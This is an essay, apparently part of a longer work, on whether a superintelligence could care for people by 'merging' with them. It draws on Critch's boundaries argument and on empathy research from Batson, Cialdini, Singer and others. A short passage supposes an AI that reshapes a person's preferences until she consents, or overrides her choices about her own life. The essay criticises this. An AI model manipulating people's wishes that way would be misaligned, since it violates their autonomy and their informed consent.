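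People also don't always do what they wish. Someone who badly wants a third slice of cake may put the rest in the freezer without violating anyone's rights. A merged agent could share Nadia's wish to swim the Channel and overrule it in the same way, as one of its own impulses. For the defence to succeed, the agent would have to share a more particular wish, that *Nadia* should decide about her own life. But it can't act on that wish unless it keeps track of which decisions are hers. The best version of the merged agent therefore has to restore much of the distinction between itself and other people that merging was supposed to remove.

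### Asking first

Some writers on AI think designers should have started with the boundary. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Andrew Critch (2022) defines a boundary as something that separates a living system from its surroundings, physically or cognitively, and that isn't just a matter of the system's own opinion. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. He argues that whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether such boundaries hold.

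Critch's argument begins with bargaining. To predict or recommend a deal, theorists usually need to know what each side gets if the talks fail, which they call the disagreement point. Critch notes that this point is stable only if something protects it. If someone can threaten you for turning down their offer, you can't just say no and carry on as before. Many people are protected by having a home to go back to and a general understanding that others will leave them alone there.

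This changes the outcome of the pill test. If Nadia can refuse and keep the life she has, nobody gets the pill without offering her at least 100. The thousand headache sufferers stand to gain 200 in total. If each gave up 0.15, she would receive 150 and come out 50 ahead, and each of them would still gain 0.05. The total is the same as before, but now everyone is better off and Nadia has agreed. This assumes that people can transfer welfare like money, which isn't always true. A real drawback of respecting boundaries is that a thousand people get their headaches if no offer would persuade her.

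A superintelligence could overcome Nadia's refusal by changing what she wants. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022), Critch calls letting someone else change your preferences "a profound kind of vulnerability". He doesn't think all such influence is bad, since people constantly pick up preferences from one another and get along better as a result. But he knows of no rules for changing preferences that are as well understood as those for updating beliefs on evidence. Partly for this reason, he treats boundaries as more basic than preferences. Other people can often check what information has crossed a boundary, but they can only infer a preference from behaviour. If an AI worked on Nadia until she begged to test the pill, giving it to her would satisfy her preference, but the AI would already have crossed her boundary.

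He also suggests how a helpful AI might work within boundaries. An electrician you hire to fix your wiring has a goal and a scope, meaning the parts of your life he may consider and affect while doing the job. He may not sneak in to unplug your heater, even to prevent an electrical fault, and he certainly may not send emails from your account. A superintelligence working this way would deal with the tooth Nadia asked about and leave her career alone. A merged agent has trouble accepting a scope, because it regards everything in her life as its own business.

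Respect for boundaries isn't enough, because an agent could respect Nadia's and still watch through the window while she choked. It also needs some concern for her, which sometimes justifies breaking down the door. Carlsmith agrees that preventing suffering can justify crossing a boundary. For example, he says that nobody may torture a child in their own living room with the blinds drawn. He adds that crossing a boundary in such cases often stops a worse violation inside. He doesn't claim to know exactly where the boundaries lie, and cites disputes over property, taxation and wild animals as examples of the difficulty.

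It is also unclear why a superintelligence would respect boundaries at all. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* discusses Critch's suggestion that different kinds of agents should, to some extent, arrive at such respect independently. That is plausible for agents who have to live and trade with one another, since each gains from having somewhere safe to retreat to, but less plausible for an agent that could take whatever it wanted from the others without fearing them. In Carlsmith's description of how Yudkowsky sees the future, only hard power and ethics can make an agent respect a boundary. If the superintelligence has nearly all the power, it will respect Nadia's fence only if it already cares whether she wants it inside.

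## Experiments on merging and helping in people

People sometimes make real sacrifices to end a stranger's suffering, and psychologists have spent decades trying to find out why. If people help because they feel merged with the sufferer, then merging leads to helping in at least one kind of mind, and someone might hope to reproduce it in a machine. The rival view gains support if people help while knowing that the sufferer is someone else. Most of the evidence comes from a long argument between two groups of psychologists, one around Daniel Batson at the University of Kansas and the other around Robert Cialdini at Arizona State University.

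### Taking Elaine's place

In 1981 Batson and four colleagues asked 44 women, all psychology students, to watch another student, "Elaine," do a memory task while she received electric shocks. The women watched one at a time and believed they were seeing Elaine live, but she was an actress on videotape. Elaine reacted badly to the shocks and explained that as a child she had fallen from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place for the remaining trials.

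Half of the viewers knew they had to watch only the first two trials, so they could refuse to take the shocks and see no more. The other half expected to watch up to ten. Each viewer had also read a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of the viewers, her answers closely resembled their own, which Batson expected to make them sympathetic, and for the rest her answers were very different. The table shows how many offered to take the shocks.

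| | Could stop watching | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the viewer | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like the viewer | 91% | 82% |

Most viewers who found Elaine unlike themselves helped if refusing meant they had to keep watching, but few helped if they could leave, so they were probably trying to end their own discomfort. Being able to leave shouldn't matter to someone who wants *her* pain to stop, because leaving does nothing for her. Viewers who found her similar to themselves helped about equally often in either case. Their rates were 91% and 82%, a difference of one person, since each group had only eleven people.

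Viewers who see themselves in Elaine might also feel merged with her, so in a second experiment Batson used a placebo instead of similarity. He told some viewers that the pill would make them feel warm and sensitive, and others that it would make them uneasy. Viewers who attributed their warm feelings to the pill would take the rest of their reaction for distress, and those who attributed their unease to it would take the rest for sympathy. Of the viewers who thought they were mainly distressed, 33% helped when they could leave and 75% when they couldn't. Of those who thought they were mainly sympathetic, 83% helped when they could leave and 58% when they couldn't.

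Batson's group got a similar pattern in 1983 by asking viewers what they felt. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, viewers could take some of the shocks in place of Elaine or a man called Charlie. When they had to watch every trial, the distressed viewers were more likely to help than the sympathetic ones. In another experiment published that year, when the shocks sounded clearly painful, even viewers who felt mostly sympathy seemed to help mainly when they had no easy way out, which falls well short of what the motivation reading requires.

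Helpers can also have selfish motives other than distress. In-Mind's *Altruism* mentions that soldiers who dive on a grenade to save their comrades may be trying to escape the guilt of letting them die. Over the next decade Batson tested explanations of this kind one by one, including guilt, shame, praise and the pleasure of seeing somebody recover. In one test he gave people a good excuse to refuse by letting them know that most others had refused. Those who felt little sympathy took the excuse, while those who felt a lot mostly helped anyway. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) concluded that sympathy produces a motive whose final goal is to benefit the other person. Batson called this the empathy-altruism hypothesis, using "empathy" to mean concern.

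### Seven pairs of circles

None of these experiments measured whether the helpers felt merged with Elaine. The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which the American psychologist Arthur Aron published with Elaine Aron and Danny Smollan in 1992, is a way to ask people about this. It consists of seven drawings, each showing two circles labelled "Self" and "Other". The circles overlap more from one drawing to the next until they nearly coincide, and people pick the drawing that best describes a relationship.

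Aron thought that in close relationships people come to treat the other's resources, outlook and character partly as their own. In a 1991 study, he and his colleagues asked married people to decide as fast as they could whether various traits described them. They answered more slowly for traits on which they and their spouse differed. A tidy man with an untidy wife, for example, would take slightly longer to press "me" for "tidy". It is harder to fake this delay out of politeness than to pick a flattering pair of circles.

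But the tidy man still presses the right button. He may have thought briefly of his wife without doubting which of them is untidy. The overlapping circles are also ambiguous, since someone may choose a large overlap simply to say that the relationship is close. In 2015 the economists Simon Gächter, Chris Starmer and Fabio Tufano found that scores on this scale correlate strongly with scores on longer questionnaires about closeness. The scale is therefore a good measure of closeness, but people can be close without ever doubting that they are separate.

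### Whether oneness explains the helping

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues used the circles to challenge Batson. They asked 90 students to describe somebody they knew and then imagine that this person had just been evicted. Depending on the group, the person was a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. The students chose how much help they would give from seven options, ranging from nothing to a free home. A separate group had rated how much of a burden each option would be for the helper. An apartment guide was rated 0.6, a few hours of driving the person around 2.9 and the free home 8.3.

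The students also rated how sympathetic, compassionate, softhearted and tender they felt. To measure "oneness", Cialdini and colleagues combined the circles with a question about how readily the student would use the word "we" for the relationship. Both ratings ran from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| Person evicted | Help offered | Concern | Oneness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near stranger | 1.20 | 3.04 | 1.52 |
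| Acquaintance | 4.13 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| Good friend | 6.63 | 4.21 | 4.52 |
| Close relative | 6.89 | 4.50 | 4.57 |

Students were about as concerned for an acquaintance as for a friend, but they felt more oneness with the friend and would do much more to help. Across all the students, help correlated with concern at 0.45 and with oneness at 0.76, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

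Concern and oneness usually go together, so concern might predict help only because people who feel concern also feel oneness. Regression, a statistical method, can estimate what each contributes when the other stays fixed. With just these two predictors and everything on the same scale, the weight for concern is

(0.45 − 0.76 × r) / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between concern and oneness. Suppose r is 0.5. The weight for concern is then 0.07 / 0.75, or about 0.09. Swapping 0.45 and 0.76 gives the weight for oneness, which is about 0.71. So concern can predict help fairly well by itself and add almost nothing once oneness is in the calculation.

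The real analysis also controlled for gender, sadness and distress, with much the same result. Oneness accounted for 30% of the variation in help that no other measure explained, and concern for less than half a percent. Cialdini and colleagues repeated the study with 74 students, who imagined that the person had died and left two children without a home. They then used both situations with 263 students and added a trivial one, in which the person needed to make a phone call. Concern stopped predicting help each time they included oneness, even when they looked only at students who had described near strangers.

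They concluded that such help may not be selfless, since the helper's "self" is partly located in the other person. They didn't call it selfish either, because they thought the contrast between selfish and selfless loses its meaning once self and other merge. They added that the merging is "conceptual, not physical". If Nadia stubs her toe, Tom may wince, but he won't feel a sharp pain in his own toe. So even if the researchers are right about why people help, their results don't support the experience reading.

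The students in these studies only said what they would do. Cialdini and colleagues reply that concern, distress and sadness were related to this stated help just as they were to help in experiments where people had a real opportunity to give it. A more serious problem is that people who choose overlapping circles have other reasons to help. Tom would choose a large overlap for Nadia and would let her sleep on his sofa for months. He might let her stay because she feels like part of him, or because she once did the same for him and their mother would be furious if he refused. Oneness would predict his help in either case. Near strangers have less shared history, so the result for them reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

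The merging account does not easily explain another result of the third study. When the need was more severe, students felt more concern and chose more demanding kinds of help, but they felt no more oneness. They would apparently do more for orphans than for someone who needed a phone, without feeling any closer to the orphans' parent than to the caller. The comparison is rough because the options for helping differed between the situations. But Cialdini and colleagues accept that oneness is not the only influence on helping.

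### The reply and the later tests

Batson and five colleagues answered with two experiments in the same issue of the journal. Students heard a radio interview with Katie Banks, an invented student whose parents had died in a car crash and who was struggling to bring up her younger brother and sister. To increase concern in some listeners, Batson's team asked them to imagine how Katie felt. They asked the others to remain objective. They also varied whether Katie attended the listeners' own university or a rival one. If concern works through a sense of being one with somebody, it should presumably produce more help for a fellow student than for a student at a rival university. Concern increased offers of help in both cases, and the team's measures of merging didn't explain the increase.

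In *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More than Superficial Helping?*, Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1997) objected that Batson hadn't measured the alternatives to altruism well enough or removed their combined effect. After new data and reanalyses, they still attributed help that involved sacrifice to merging and thought that concern by itself produces superficial help at best. "Superficial" is an odd word for the help Elaine's viewers offered, since they expected to receive the shocks. But Cialdini's side could reply that those viewers may also have felt at one with her.

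In *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping: Still no evidence for altruism* (2002), Maner, Luce and colleagues then used Batson's method of asking people to imagine a sufferer's feelings. As before, people who felt more concern helped more, but this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for oneness and negative feelings.

In 2018, William McAuliffe and three colleagues published a larger online test, having registered their predictions and analysis in advance. They measured the quality of the support people gave to a distressed person. This time concern predicted the quality of support after they accounted for the other measures, and neither self-focused emotions nor merging explained the result. Writing a kind message is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a spare room, so Cialdini could still be right about help that requires a larger sacrifice. But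 the 2018 test had a large sample and a fixed plan, and its result counts against the claim that concern is only a sign of felt oneness.

In all of these studies, experimenters could change how much concern people felt, but they mostly only measured oneness. Showing that oneness causes helping would require raising it without changing concern, obligation or affection, and it isn't obvious how to do that.

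### Whether merging could explain the helping at all

The philosopher Joshua May (2011) argues in *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging* that the merging account would fail even with better data. He asks what helpers would have to believe and want for the account to be true.

Nobody in these experiments showed any sign of believing that they existed in two bodies, and Cialdini and colleagues deny that this is what they meant. If Tom believed that he existed in both his own body and Nadia's, that would explain very well why he takes her to the dentist, since he would be looking after himself. But the belief would be a delusion, and to explain why people help more when they feel concern, the concern would have to cause the delusion.

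Perhaps Tom has only a blurred idea of who is suffering, and wants *someone* to feel better without any definite idea of whether that is Nadia or himself. May doubts that people can think about persons in this way. Even if they can, he says, the blur makes it harder to explain what Tom does. To pick up a cup of coffee, you have to think of it as a thing in front of you and not as part of yourself. Similarly, Tom has to keep track of the bad tooth being in somebody else's mouth, or he might book the appointment for himself. If he does, and wants that other person to feel better for her own sake, his motive is at least partly altruistic.

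Or Tom might think that Nadia shares some of his characteristics, such as his sense of humour. But wanting good things for a person who shares your sense of humour is still wanting them for that person. May allows that the motive might be selfish if Tom took Nadia's happiness to be the very same thing as his own. However, this doesn't explain why people also feel more concern for somebody who merely shares their age, gender or background.

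May's argument seems right about people, but it applies less well to machines. A program running in two data centres exists in two places and could believe so without being deluded. It could perhaps classify Nadia's body as a third place and still know that her body was the one that needed a dentist, just as you know which of your feet is sore. So the identity reading could still be true of a superintelligence. But if May is right, human kindness is not an example of it.

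In a later chapter, *Empathy and Intersubjectivity*, May (2017) notes that some theorists hope merging will provide a radical form of altruism, while others fear it makes altruism impossible. He suggests that both sides may exaggerate how much merging happens. Empathy might still help people see that favouring themselves is arbitrary, which is close to Nagel's conclusion in the burn ward.

### Imagining her and imagining yourself

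People often describe empathy as putting yourself in someone else's shoes, but this can mean two things. Tom can imagine how Nadia feels, or he can imagine how he would feel if he had her toothache. Adam Smith's example of the bereaved father depends on the same difference.

In 1997, Batson, Shannon Early and Giovanni Salvarani compared two ways of imagining another person's trouble. Students listened to an invented radio interview with a young woman in serious trouble. The researchers told a third of them to remain objective, a third to imagine how she felt, and a third to imagine how they themselves would feel in her situation. Both groups told to imagine feelings reported concern, but the students who imagined themselves in her place reported more personal distress than those who imagined her feelings.

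This is a problem for the idea that a mind gets empathy automatically by modelling other people on itself. Such modelling is more like the third instruction than the second. If people are any guide, it adds distress, the feeling that made Elaine's viewers leave when they could. But the experiment measured feelings, not helping, so it doesn't show that the distress would have outweighed the concern.

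Later work has cast doubt on how much either kind of imagining increases concern. Many experiments compared people told to imagine a sufferer's feelings with people told to remain objective. Michael McCullough (2019), in *Empathy*, points out that without a third group given no instructions, nobody can tell whether imagining raised concern or objectivity lowered it. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane et al., 2020), which McCullough co-wrote, reports a meta-analysis of the available experiments. Compared with no instructions, instructions to remain objective reduced concern, but instructions to imagine, whether from the other person's point of view or one's own, didn't significantly increase it.

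So people seem to feel concern by default when they hear about somebody in distress, and they can suppress it with some effort. This means that many of Batson's "low-concern" listeners were ordinary people whose concern the instructions had reduced, though it doesn't damage his argument about what concern does. It also gives little reason to expect a mind to become caring by taking up other points of view, because the listeners who did so on request ended up caring about as much as they would have anyway.

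### Training people to share pain or to care

A few minutes of instructions may be too little to change anybody. In a study published in 2014, Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and their colleagues tried training instead. They first taught volunteers to share other people's suffering as fully as they could. After this training, the volunteers felt worse when watching short films of people in distress than they had before it. The researchers then taught the same volunteers compassion, through exercises in cultivating warm, benevolent feelings, first towards people close to them and then towards others. When the volunteers watched such films again, their negative feelings had fallen back and their positive feelings had increased. A comparison group that practised memorizing things showed no such changes.

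Brain scans of the volunteers also showed that the two kinds of training affected different regions. Everyone learned to share pain first and compassion second, so some of the improvement might have come from practice or from relief at stopping the first exercise. The volunteers also had no chance to help anyone while watching the films. But Susanne Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer reported in 2011 that a short course in compassion made people more helpful to strangers in a computer game, while a memory course didn't.

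Singer's group later ran a much longer programme, the ReSource Project, with three-month courses on attention, on compassion and related feelings, and on understanding other people's thoughts. In 2018 Anne Böckler and colleagues reported that the compassion course increased generosity in tasks such as giving money to strangers or charities, but the course on understanding others didn't. Pearce would say, correctly, that three months of practice still gives only a very partial understanding. But if understanding others brought concern with it, one might expect a small gain in understanding to increase concern a little.

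These studies fit the rival view well. Volunteers who took on more of the suffering mainly felt worse, while those who practised wishing others well became more helpful without feeling the pain themselves. But the people who signed up for months of meditation may have been unusually willing to become kinder, and they already had human feelings.

### Who gets the concern

People help friends more than strangers, members of their own group more than outsiders, and similar strangers more than dissimilar ones, according to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, which suggests that similarity may be a rough sign of shared genes. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025), a handbook chapter, reviews evidence that people who share another's pain often help, but that this depends on whether the two belong to the same group and how close they are.

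Mark Levine and colleagues showed in 2005 that a writing task can be enough to change whom people treat as part of their group. They recruited Manchester United supporters and had each of them write about supporting the team. As each supporter walked to another building, a jogger fell in front of him and held his ankle, apparently in pain. Of the supporters, 12 of 13 helped when the jogger wore a United shirt, 3 of 10 when he wore the shirt of Liverpool, a rival team, and 4 of 12 when he wore a plain shirt. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new United supporters, who wrote about being football fans in general. This time 8 of 10 helped when the jogger wore a United shirt, 7 of 10 when he wore a Liverpool shirt, and 2 of 9 when he wore a plain one.

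This result gives the identity reading some support, because changing who counted as "us" changed who got help. But "us" meant a group of people, and supporters could help the jogger without thinking his ankle was their own. Widening the group also didn't help the man who wasn't visibly a fan. A superintelligence that identified with everything intelligent might likewise fail to help a person it considered unintelligent.

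The psychologist Paul Bloom focuses on these limits in his book *Against Empathy* (2016). By "empathy" he means affective empathy. He compares it to a spotlight that shows one person vividly and leaves everyone else in the dark. He says people tend to point it at those who are near, attractive or like them. He would rather people relied on compassion and on reasoning about what does the most good.

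Some of Bloom's best evidence comes from Batson. In a 1995 experiment, students read about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her remaining life more comfortable. The students could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. A third of those who had tried to remain objective moved her up, compared with almost three-quarters of those who had imagined how she felt.

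But Batson used those instructions to produce concern for Sheri, not to make anyone share her pain. The result therefore also counts against the compassion Bloom recommends, unless that compassion comes with some commitment to fairness, because a person can want one child's good for her own sake and still forget the other children.

Bloom also argues that our feelings don't respond to how many people are suffering. In a well-known 2007 study, people gave about twice as much of their money when they read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, as when they read statistics about millions of hungry Africans. That result may not be reliable, because Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with about a thousand people and found no such difference.

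The psychologist Daryl Cameron has argued, in reply to the case against empathy, that people partly choose its limits. In 2011 he and Keith Payne had people read about either one child or eight children in danger in Darfur. Those who expected to be asked for money felt less for the eight than for the one, while those who didn't expect a request showed no such drop. People seemed able to feel for eight children but suppressed the feeling when it might cost them money.

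If Cameron is right, people who want to empathize more widely could learn to. That makes empathy's narrow focus less of a concern, but it adds to the worry that a superintelligence would turn down its own distress instead of helping, since even people, who can barely control their feelings, seem to do this.

Similarity may also matter less to concern than the group experiments suggest. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson traces concern for strangers to parents' care for their young, which people can extend to others who seem to need it. He and his colleagues had found in 2005 that students felt more sympathy for an injured child, dog or puppy than for an injured student, though the student was by far the most like them. If human concern did grow out of parental care, it began as attachment to someone small and helpless who was clearly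 not oneself. The maternal instinct that Hinton proposes would then be a better model for a caring machine than an overlap between self and other.

### From students to machines

The experiments can't show whether a machine would have any concern to extend to others. Everyone who watched Elaine already had a human capacity for concern, and Batson changed only how much of it she received. The meta-analysis has the same limitation, because it found a default in humans. Whether that default comes from evolution, upbringing or both, an AI wouldn't acquire it just by being intelligent.

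The people in these studies also didn't merge with anyone as fully as the identity reading requires. A student who circles a 7 for her sister still knows that they are two separate people. Complete merging might make an agent far more helpful than she is or, as with the man and his diseased leg, far more dangerous. A mild feeling of oneness is poor evidence for either.

Researchers also can't interpret a language model's answers to the same tests as they would a person's. The model could choose the overlapping circles and offer to take Elaine's shocks because it had learned from human writing what a kind person would do, and its training text may well include descriptions of the Elaine experiment. It also has no body to shock, so the offer would not put it at risk of pain from the shocks. Batson could learn about his viewers' motives because they disliked pain and could walk out of the room.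 To run a comparable test on a machine, researchers would first have to find out what it would try to avoid and what would count as leaving.

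## Brain imaging and unusual human cases

Batson had to infer his viewers' motives from whether they stayed in the room. Brain scans offer another kind of evidence. If our brains treat other people's pain as our own, Tom's brain should respond much the same way when he has a toothache and when he watches Nadia with hers. Most of the studies below use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of which parts of the brain are more active.

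### Couples in the scanner

Tania Singer and colleagues published the best-known comparison, *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). Each woman lay in the scanner with her partner in the same room. Sometimes she received a painful stimulus, and sometimes a symbol on a screen showed that her partner was receiving one, so she knew he was in pain without seeing him grimace.

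Both kinds of pain activated her anterior insula, a region of folded cortex on each side of the brain, and the front part of her anterior cingulate cortex, which lies near the midline. They also activated parts of the brainstem and cerebellum. Women with higher scores on empathy questionnaires showed more activity in the first two regions. But only a woman's own pain activated the back of the insula and the somatosensory cortex, which help register where pain is and how intense it is.

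Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of a loved one's pain but not the sensation. If they are right, Tom could share some of what makes Nadia's toothache bad without feeling an ache in his jaw. That would support part of the experience reading, in the version where Tom has his own pain, similar to Nadia's.

Other laboratories have found the same overlap many times. In *Meta-analytic evidence for common and distinct neural networks* (2011), Claus Lamm, Jean Decety and Singer combined brain maps from nine studies and the locations of brain activity reported in 32. Other people's pain consistently activated the anterior insula and a nearby part of the cingulate cortex. The rest of the response depended on how people learned about the pain. Photographs of injured hands and feet tended to activate regions involved in understanding actions, while symbols tended to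 activate regions used to work out what others are thinking.

### One region, two patterns

Two experiences can activate the same region of the brain for different reasons, just as the lights on one floor of an office may be on because the accountants are working late or because the cleaners have arrived.

A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing thousands of neurons. In a simplified region with only four voxels, Tom's brain activity might rise by 3, 1, 3 and 1 when he has a toothache, and by 1, 3, 1 and 3 when he watches Nadia have one. The average rise is 2 both times, so a map of average activity would show a perfect overlap. But adding the first and third numbers and subtracting the second and fourth gives 4 for Tom's own pain and −4 for Nadia's, so the two patterns are easy to tell apart.

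Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, used weighted sums like this across the whole brain. They applied three levels of painful heat to the arms and feet of 28 people and showed them photographs of injured hands and feet. One set of weights, from earlier research, tracked how much pain a person felt. The researchers found a second set that tracked how painful the photographs seemed. They then tested how often each set could pick out the more painful of two conditions, where guessing would be right half the time.

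| | Heat on one's own body | Photographs of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for one's own pain | 100% | 32% |
| Pattern for seen pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither accuracy, 32% or 64%, differed reliably from guessing. The pattern for one's own pain relied on the insula, the cingulate cortex and somatosensory regions, while the pattern for seen pain relied mostly on regions involved in thinking about other minds. Both kinds of pain activated the anterior insula and cingulate cortex, as in Singer's study. But even when Krishnan and colleagues looked for patterns only within those regions, a pattern that tracked one kind of pain couldn't predict the other.

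The volunteers were told to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies, which should have made the two patterns as similar as possible. So even imagining an injury to oneself seems quite unlike a weak version of being injured.

The overlap Singer found may therefore have little to do with pain. Krishnan and colleagues point out that the anterior insula and cingulate cortex are among the most frequently active regions across more than 3,500 imaging studies of all kinds. Part of the cingulate cortex that usually responds to pain can also be active in people born unable to feel any. A 2018 meta-analysis, *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, found that other people's distress activates many of the same regions even when nobody is in physical pain. Tom's insula might respond to Nadia's toothache because it upsets him and matters to him rather than because it is painful.

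These results don't rule out some sharing between felt and seen pain. Heat on the arm and a photograph of a stranger's trapped finger are very different events, and a loved one's real pain in the same room might have more in common with one's own. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design their method to be as sensitive as possible to shared patterns. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* mentions single neurons in the cingulate cortex that responded to both felt and seen pain. But for most people, most of the time, these results count against the experience reading.

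### A painkiller for someone else's pain

An overlap in a scan also can't show whether Tom's response to Nadia's pain depends on whatever produces his own pain. *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* (Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues, 2015) tested this by reducing people's own pain and checking whether their empathy fell too.

The researchers gave some volunteers a dummy pill, which a doctor described as an expensive and highly effective painkiller. To make the pill seem to work, they then gave these volunteers weaker shocks but let them believe the shocks were strong. A control group received no pill. In the scanner, volunteers either received shocks or saw signs that another participant was receiving them. The other participant was an actress who received no shocks.

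The pill group knew she hadn't taken a painkiller, but they still rated her pain lower than the control group did and found it less unpleasant to witness. The placebo reduced volunteers' own pain by 0.79 standard deviations, their ratings of her pain by 0.52, and the unpleasantness of witnessing it by 0.44. The pill group also had less activity in the left anterior insula and the cingulate cortex, both when they were in pain and when they watched her in pain. In a second experiment, with 50 people, the researchers added naltrexone, which blocks the effects of the body's own opioids. The drug eliminated the placebo's effect on people's own pain and on their empathy.

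This is some of the best evidence that people rely on their own pain when they respond to someone else's. But they could do so without feeling a second pain themselves. If a shock barely hurts Tom, he may infer that the same shock barely hurts Nadia, and so be less upset. He would be using his own pain to judge hers, much as Adam Smith thought we must. Rütgen and colleagues claim only a "partial equivalence" between the two kinds of pain, and they accept that naltrexone may have changed people's empathy only by restoring their own pain.

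Later placebo studies gave mixed results on whether people also share the sensory side of others' pain. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, reported that a placebo reduced activity in the back of the insula when people looked at pictures of others in pain. But Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, found no reduction in empathy that was specific to the sensory side.

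In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), two of them from Rütgen's original group, tested naltrexone without a placebo painkiller. They gave it to 35 people without revealing what it was, so that expectations about painkillers wouldn't affect the results. People found their own shocks less painful and another person's shocks less unpleasant to witness, although the researchers had predicted that blocking natural opioids would make people's own pain worse and increase their empathy. The drug didn't significantly change how painful people thought the other person's shocks were, or how long they could keep a hand in cold water.

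The two feelings fell together, which fits the idea of a shared mechanism. But the researchers had expected them to rise, so the result only weakly supports the theory behind that prediction. The effects were modest, and a technical fault left the team without useful brain data from this task. Braunstein and colleagues also note that no independent group has yet replicated their laboratory's placebo findings, although researchers have reported similar effects from the painkiller acetaminophen.

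### People who feel what they see

Averages can hide a minority who do feel other people's pain. As many as one person in four reports this, according to *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used videos of injections and minor sports injuries to find such people among students. Some felt pain in the matching part of their own body, while others felt a general pain they couldn't locate.

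Li's team then compared 40 of these students with 25 who didn't feel others' pain. In the scanner, symbols showed whether the student or the experimenter was getting a shock, and how strong it was. Average activity in each brain region didn't distinguish the two groups. But when the researchers trained a computer to tell from finer patterns of activity who was getting the shock, it was less accurate for students who reported feeling others' pain. Their brains apparently responded more similarly to their own shocks and the experimenter's.

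This supports the experience reading better than the overlap in Singer's couples does, because the people with more similar brain patterns also said it hurt. It gives less support to the identity reading, because a student can have similar responses to both shocks and still know that only one of the hands is hers.

Mirror-touch synaesthesia, Pearce's model for a superintelligence that feels our pain, is more unusual. *Why vicarious experience is not an instance of synesthesia* cites an estimate that about 1.6% of people have it. Most people's brains respond when they see somebody touched, but people with the condition consciously feel a touch on their own bodies, as Banissy and Ward (2013) explain in *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia*. If Tom had the condition, he might watch someone stroke Nadia's cheek and feel fingers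 on his own.

In a 2007 experiment, Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward touched people who were watching someone else being touched, and asked them to report only the touches on their own bodies. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia sometimes mistook a touch they saw for one on their own body. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* describes two explanations, which could both be true. The brain regions that process touch may respond so strongly in these people that the response becomes conscious, or these people may be less able to distinguish their own bodies from other people's.

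It isn't clear that people with mirror-touch synaesthesia are kinder than others. Banissy and Ward found that they scored higher on the part of an empathy questionnaire that deals with emotional reactions. But Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues (2016), in *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy*, tested the largest group until then and did not find greater empathy. They also found that the condition can occur with autism. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing who helps, and someone who feels every injection he watches may learn to avoid seeing people in pain.

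### Empathy on request

Psychopathy seems the opposite case, since people with it are callous and often appear unmoved by others' suffering. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched videos of hands interacting, including one hand hurting another. The researchers also did similar things to the participants' own hands, to find out which brain regions responded when the participants felt them firsthand.

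When the offenders simply watched, those regions responded less than in the comparison group. When Meffert's team then told everyone to try to feel with the people in the videos, the difference between the groups became much smaller. The team concluded that psychopaths can have such responses, but have them less readily unless they try.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes this interpretation as consistent with other research but somewhat speculative, since it rests only on brain activity. The instruction might have made the offenders pay closer attention to the hands without making them share any feeling. Another 2013 study, *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, had less encouraging results. When participants imagined that a pictured injury was happening to someone else, those with stronger interpersonal and emotional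 traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the insula and the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, according to *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*.

If Meffert's interpretation is right, a person can be able to share other people's feelings and still routinely ignore their suffering. A torturer might even turn the ability on to find out what hurts most, then turn it off when he has learned enough. This makes it doubtful that sharing feelings is enough to make someone care. But the researchers didn't give the offenders a chance to help anyone, so nobody knows whether they cared more while they were trying to empathize.

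### Giving a kidney to a stranger

Fewer than 350 Americans a year donate a kidney to a stranger. These donors come closer than most people to the motivation reading. *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Cardinale and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 donors with 27 similar people who hadn't donated. Participants felt painful pressure on a thumbnail and also watched a stranger go through the same thing.

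In the anterior insula, donors' responses to their own pain and to the stranger's overlapped more, both during the pain and during the fearful wait before it. Donors who responded more strongly to their own pain in the left insula also tended to respond more strongly to the stranger's. Christian Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the researchers believe people can overcome the usual bias against empathizing with strangers, though they warned that their findings might not apply to less exceptional people.

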